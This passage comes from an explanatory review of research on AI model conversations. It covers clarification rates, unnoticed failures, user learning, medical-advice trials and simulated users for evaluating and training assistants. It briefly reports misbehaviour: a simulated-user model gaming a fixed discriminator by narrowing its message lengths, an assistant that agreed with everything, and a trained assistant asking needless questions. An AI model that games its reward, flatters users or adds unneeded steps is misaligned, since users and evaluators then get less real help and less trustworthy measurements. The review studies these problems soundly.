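| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
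| User rewords a request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies or asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies or asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. The people playing clerks clarified in 2% of their messages, as rarely as the models did.

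The models differed more from the clerks in how often they asked for further details to continue a task, such as the day of a booking. Users asked 15.6 times as many such questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human clerks did. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since a clerk has to know the day to book a table, but a chatbot can write a cover letter without knowing much about the applicant.

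Users who had corrected a misunderstanding were also more likely to have to correct another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe early failures as cascading into later ones, but a vague or difficult request could also cause several failures in a row without one causing the next. The experiments in which researchers edit the assistant's earlier answers are better evidence of whether one failure causes another.

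Some users correct the assistant by starting a new conversation. In 10.7% of WildChat sessions, the opening message repaired or reworded a request from the previous half hour. Someone who read only the earlier conversation might think the user had left satisfied.

The researchers also built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the opening request alone whether the user would later correct the assistant, clarify something, ask for more or do none of these. The assistant should ask a clarifying question if the model predicted a correction or clarification, ask a question that moves the task forward if it predicted a request for more, and otherwise answer the request.

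Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23.2%, while random choice would score 33%. They were right 96.1% of the time when no question was needed and 2.2% of the time when one was, which means they almost always answered without asking.

The low scores show that these models rarely asked clarifying questions, but they are weaker evidence of how often the models should have asked. The predictor was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.61, although the researchers kept only requests where it had been right and favoured those where it was most confident. Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, but a list of common causes would help most people who ask that.

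Llama-3.1-8B's score rose to 54.5% when a predictor of the same kind supplied the type of question to ask. This suggests that a model can ask more selectively, but the test favours the method because similar predictors were used to select the requests.

### Failures that nobody complains about

A user who doesn't notice that the menu contains marzipan won't complain about it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looks for such cases by having language models read WildChat conversations and judge whether the user achieved their goal. A failure is *visible* if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the assistant, and *invisible* if the user gives no sign of a problem. The paper sorts invisible failures into eight categories, and one conversation can belong to several. The dinner examples are invented.

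| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The user accepts a confident but false statement | "Marzipan is nut-free" |
| Silent mismatch | A plausible answer serves a different goal | A catering plan for someone who is cooking |
| Drift | The answers lose touch with the original request | Advice on table decorations, with no more mention of the budget |
| Death spiral | The assistant keeps giving much the same answer | The almond cake returns in every menu |
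| Contradiction unravel | The assistant contradicts itself without saying so | The salmon costs 90 euros, then 60 |
| Walkaway | The user stops before the problem is solved | The last menu still has no main course |
| Partial recovery | The assistant fixes only part of a problem | The new menu has no nuts but costs 215 euros |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't reach the goal, and no other category explains why | |

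The study has two versions, with very different failure rates. In the first, one model labelled each conversation with any of 28 signals, such as a factual error or a user's correction. It found a failed goal in 29,640 of 168,563 conversations (18%), and 78% of these failures were invisible. The revised version covered 100,000 conversations. Three models labelled the signals separately, and another model used their labels to decide whether anything went wrong. It found failures in 63% of conversations, and 79% of these were invisible.

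Both samples come from WildChat, so the change in method probably explains most of the jump from 18% to 63%. Neither figure is a reliable failure rate, even for the assistants of 2023. The invisible share varies less between the two versions, but it partly reflects how short the conversations are. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of conversations had only one user message, so those users never responded to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share drops to 54.7% in the first version and 50% in the revised one.

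No category covers only dropped constraints. Drift comes closest because its definition includes losing the user's specific requirements. Silent mismatch covers misread goals. In the first version, drift was the most common category and occurred in more than 22% of failures. But drift is also hard to identify consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.3 in the revised version's reliability checks, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for the confidence trap.

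Potts and Sudhof also had Claude Opus 4.6 review about a thousand of the failures from the first version. It labeled 45% as cases where the assistant went ahead with an ambiguous request without acknowledging the ambiguity, and 79% as cases where the assistant should have raised an ambiguity or asked for missing details instead of answering. At least 34% therefore received the second label without the first, which suggests that the model applied the second label rather freely. A similar label in the revised version had a kappa of just 0.21. The sample included extra cases from the rarer categories, so these percentages don't describe failures in WildChat as a whole.

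The same reviewer rated 94% of the failures as likely to persist with a more capable model. This prediction is consistent with Su and Cardie's finding that models often recognise ambiguity without asking about it, but it comes from a single model, and only conversations with newer models can test it.

In their fluency study, Potts and Sudhof asked which users notice failures. They excluded the image-prompt template and the bot, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how skilfully the user worked with the assistant in each conversation. Failures occurred in 64% of the conversations with the highest rating and 24% of those with the lowest. But 59% of the failures in the highest-rated conversations were visible, compared with 12% in the lowest-rated ones.

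The highly rated users also brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5, which may explain many of their extra failures. The visibility result follows partly from how users were rated, because refining and questioning answers raises a user's rating and also makes failures visible.

Skilled users also missed some failures. Conversations with both noticed and missed failures appear to make up about 19% of failures in the top group and 2% in the bottom group. Including these, about 26% of the top group's conversations contained a failure that the user missed, compared with 21% of the bottom group's.

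### Do people learn to specify more?

People who use an assistant for months could learn to mention constraints such as a budget or an allergy in their first message. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users between April and September 2024. The average length of a user's sentences, their rough measure of complexity, rose by only 6 to 10% over a person's time on the service, about a third of the rise across all users in the same period. Most of the overall change came from new users, who wrote differently from those who had joined earlier.

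The heaviest users also wrote longer sentences than others from the start, so practice doesn't explain most of the difference between the groups. Over time, people tried roughly 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task per stretch of use. In WildChat, individual users' sentences didn't get longer, but the researchers could identify users only by their internet addresses, which is unreliable.

Sentence length is a poor measure of how much someone specifies. For example, "No nuts. Under 200 euros. Ready by seven." gives three constraints in three short sentences. A better study would count the constraints in each person's first message and those they had to add later.

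Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked at wording more closely. They took the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 people and separated the task from the phrasing around it, such as "please" or "I need". For regular users, they then counted how many different tasks and phrasings a person had tried after i conversations:

Tasks ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

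Phrasings ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, the average regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four phrasings. Most of the variety in phrasing came in the first five conversations. Different people settled on different phrasings, so they hadn't all discovered the same best way to ask.

People's early wording predicted their later wording. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This could be *path dependence*, where an early and partly accidental choice becomes a habit, or some people may just be more polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two with a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline. But whether someone wrote "please" early is also a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't fully distinguish a habit from a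 trait. The researchers acknowledge that the data can't establish cause.

The study counts constraints as part of the task, so people whose phrasing has become fixed may still be learning to state them. One user began with polite wording such as "Please" and "i need", then dropped it. In later conversations, they kept adding a constraint like "simple words only in 60 words" to quite different tasks. This user seems to have learned exactly what to specify as their phrasing became simpler.

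People may also depart from their habits when the assistant changes. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their recent messages than those recent messages had differed from each other. These people may have been experimenting again, or they may have saved different tasks for the stronger model.

Newer data shows larger differences between experienced and recent users. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared February conversations from people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with those from everyone else. The experienced group refined their work more often, and The Decoder reports that they were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just hand over an instruction. Their conversations also succeeded about 5 points more often. This gap in success was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people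 doing the same narrow type of task, and 4 points when it also controlled for the model, country and type of use.

Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but notes that early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, and that people who got poor results may have left before six months. The Copilot study supports the explanation that skill differed from the start, since its heaviest users stood out from their earliest conversations. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so if experienced users state their goals more clearly, it may recognise their successes more easily.

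## Experiments with people and with more realistic simulated users

In usage logs, experienced users seem to get more out of an assistant, but researchers can't tell from logs how much of a model's knowledge reaches the person asking. They can measure this in an experiment, where they know the right answer and can also give the whole problem to the model alone. People leave out facts that turn out to matter, answer half of a question and accept wrong assumptions. Language models that simulate users tend to be clear and cooperative, so tests that rely on them can miss these failures.

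### What the model knew and what people got

Several controlled studies have used medical advice, where mistakes can do more harm than in menu planning. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, each of which also included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Doctors had already agreed on the right action and listed the relevant conditions.

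The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage. The first two rows are averages over the three models.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
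| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 68.6% |
| Participant, in the final answer | less than 34.5% |

More than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants' final lists were right 38.7% of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

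The earlier loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

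The table probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists several has more chances to be right than participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

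People using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of that group did so. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that access to these models didn't help with these scenarios. It is weaker evidence about people with real symptoms, who can notice things a written scenario leaves out, and about today's models, since the study ran in autumn 2024.

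Medical training may help people use the same kind of tool, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students in which those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians did not reason significantly better with a model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone.

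Experts can also accept a wrong answer from a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered each question unaided, saw a model's answer, and then kept or changed their own. This design reveals when a physician gives up a right answer for a wrong one. No group used a search engine, so the study can't show whether the model was better than one.

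How a user presents the facts can also change the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation nearly twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

### The same tasks with simulated users

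Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten conversations or in none. The simulated patients named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios than people did, so a developer couldn't have used these simulations to predict where people would have trouble.

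Customer-service agents can also succeed more often with simulated customers than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks, a role normally given to a simulator. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its turns were very short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers up front, so the agent had less to find out.

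Success was hard to measure. τ-Bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, but participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful. Some may be failures that the participants didn't notice, and others may be solutions that the check didn't allow for.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer in 18 of the shopping tasks. GPT-4o had already attempted each task five times with another copy of itself as the customer, and the researchers chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% of attempts at those it had solved three times out of five.

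Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderate ones. The underestimate is partly a result of how they chose the tasks. The agent may have failed all five simulated runs of a task by chance, and its success rate with people can't be lower than zero. Averaged over all six difficulty levels, the success rate was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. This overall gap is smaller than the one between groups of speakers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

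The causes of failure differed more than the rates. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus mostly on the agent's own mistakes and do little to help it handle confused customers.

Simulated users also make mistakes, such as leaking information, inventing facts or stopping early. These mistakes change the task but may not change the agent's score, so *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately. It measures whether the simulated user sticks to its role, not whether it resembles a person.

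### Training a model to be the user

Most simulators are assistants told to act like a user, and their assistant habits are hard to suppress. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a simulated user ask a quiz question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time.

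Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. UserLM-8b learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the real user had stopped. The quiz trick worked on it about 6% of the time.

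The researchers then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 maths and Python problems with different simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more, varied its wording, and revealed the request over about two to seven turns. It also added its own demands, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands, at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

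Naous and colleagues treat the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but some of the 17-point drop may be due to the simulator's limitations. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, while the GPT-based users conveyed about 85%, so the assistant had less information to use. Zhou and colleagues also found that agents did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, which they attributed to its difficulty following complex instructions. The result with people on these problems could lie between the two scores, but the experiment didn't include any.

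### Staying on task and sounding natural

The successor, UserLM-2.0, aims to fix the missing information without making the user sound like an assistant. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, started from a model trained on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

Reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

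Quality is scored 1 or 0 and catches basic faults such as copying out the task or slipping into the assistant's role. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the user conveys. Termination rewards ending the conversation once the user has conveyed everything and penalizes ending it sooner. For naturalness, a second network, the *discriminator*, classifies users as simulated or real, and the simulator is rewarded when it is classified as real. The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned to keep its messages within a narrow range of lengths that the discriminator classified as real every time, but other detectors rarely did.

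A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the details and was misclassified by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Details covered | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
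| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. The strictest detector, trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages, gave them an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with 96.4% for real users' messages.

Simulated conversations are also valid much less often as requests get more complicated. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 91% of tasks with one detail to convey, 50% with three and 13% with seven, while the rate for real conversations stayed at 68% or above. Simulated users are therefore least dependable for requests with many constraints, where a budget or allergy they fail to mention could look like the assistant's mistake.

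Real users conveyed 56% of the details in their first message, compared with 70 to 77% for ordinary assistants playing users, which is one of the clearest differences between them. So people don't state everything at once, but they also don't reveal just one fact per turn, as the simulated user in the original sharded test did. Real users were also briefer, using about 34 words per detail compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0.

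### Measuring a whole population of users

A simulator could produce believable conversations one at a time and still be wrong about users as a group, for instance if every simulated user were patient. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared groups of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations, separately for coding and writing:

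1. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers.
2. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
3. The researchers compared the share of real conversations in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q.

They summarized the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

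JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c) log [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> Q(c) log [Q(c) / M(c)]

M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over the clusters. The result is zero if both groups behave in the same ways equally often. It rises if simulated users lack a common human behaviour or show one that is rare in people.

Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Of the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding, with a difference of 0.246. UserLM-8b came closest on writing, with a difference of 0.411, though it had been trained on conversations from the same collection. On coding, Gemini reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users and added thanks, greetings and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed.

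Choosing randomly between two simulators sometimes helped. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 this way gave a score of 0.226 on coding, slightly better than either alone but still about eight times the difference between real groups. The method depends on a language model's descriptions of behaviour. As a check, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions and picked the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time.

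### Training assistants with different simulated users

A simulated user's resemblance to people matters less if an unrealistic one trains an equally good assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. All the simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to play a user: a plain version, one whose conversations began with a real user's message, and one with personalities such as "impatient". The fourth was trained on WildChat users' messages, much like UserLM.

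Each practice conversation had up to five user turns. Two LLM judges that were given the user's goal then scored the conversation, and reinforcement learning used the scores to train the assistant. The assistant was not given the goal and had to infer it from the messages.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, which supplies real conversations that stop just before the last answer, and a checklist for judging the answer an assistant gives. Then 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The last two columns show how often each trained assistant beat the original, with a tie counted as half a win.

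| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | | |
| Prompted, plain | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | |
| Prompted, with personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | |
| Trained on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Participants showed no detectable preference between the original assistant and the one that had practised with the plain prompted user. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the trained user to both, choosing it over the plain prompted user's assistant 57.3% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for both win rates are entirely above 50%. People didn't try the other two assistants, so the evidence that adding personalities doesn't close the gap comes only from WildBench. That benchmark favours the trained user because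 its conversations come from WildChat, as does the trained user's training data.

Another test suggests that the plain version failed because the assistant that practised with it learned to please one very predictable simulated user. That assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the plain user but 72.9 with the trained one. The assistant that practised with the trained user scored 88.7 with the plain user and 82.5 with the trained one. Moving the prompted user with personalities to a larger model brought no significant gain, but a larger trained user produced a better assistant.

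The gains were mostly in open-ended work. On WildBench, the assistant that practised with the trained simulated user became clearer and more specific, but showed no significant change in numerical accuracy, code correctness or keeping to a length and format. Some participants found its answers too long when they wanted something brief. More realistic practice therefore seems to improve how an assistant engages with a person, without making it noticeably better at meeting exact constraints.

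The trained user in this experiment is the "best earlier simulator" in Gul and colleagues' comparison, where only 14.1% of its conversations were valid. A simulator can evidently be useful for training even if it often drops part of the task. Such omissions are a bigger problem when measuring an assistant, because they lower the assistant's score for the simulator's mistakes.

### Rewarding what happens after a reply

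A question about whether the user is cooking or ordering in looks less helpful than a finished menu, if a judge sees only that one reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore trained an assistant on the expected effect of each reply. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns in several different ways, and the reply earns the average of this score:

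Score = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures success at the task, such as whether the final program works. The middle term, weighted by λ, penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. J is an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and had 201 people write documents with it, with the original model, or with the original prompted to ask questions. People rated their satisfaction 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another said the trained model asked for information they had already given.

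CollabLLM's result seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues', since CollabLLM was also trained with a prompted model as the user, yet people liked it better. But the experiments used different assistants, rewards and training tasks, and CollabLLM's participants each rated one assistant instead of comparing two. A prompted model may be a good enough simulated user when the reward and training tasks closely match what people will do.

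The 10.4% time saving amounts to about three minutes, since conversations averaged 28.4 minutes including breaks. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the times show how quickly people got through a long conversation, but not whether they would have finished in fewer turns. The workers also received a flat fee per conversation, which gave them a reason to hurry.

In the simulated tests, Wu and colleagues counted the tokens the assistant wrote. The best version wrote 2,000 per document, compared with 2,490 for the original model. Token counts are easy to collect, but a question that takes thought to answer can have as few tokens as a sentence the user can skim. Zhou and colleagues measured the burden on users more directly by asking participants about the number of questions and the effort of answering them. Ratings from simulated users can't easily replace those from people.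 GPT-5.1, for example, responded much more favorably than the participants when asked whether it would use the agent again.

Telling a model to ask questions can slow the user down. CollabLLM was 15.6% faster than the prompted version and 10.4% faster than the original, which implies that the prompted version was about 6% slower than the original. Training also led the model to ask more questions, including needless ones. On a separate set of questions about short passages, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, and in 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.
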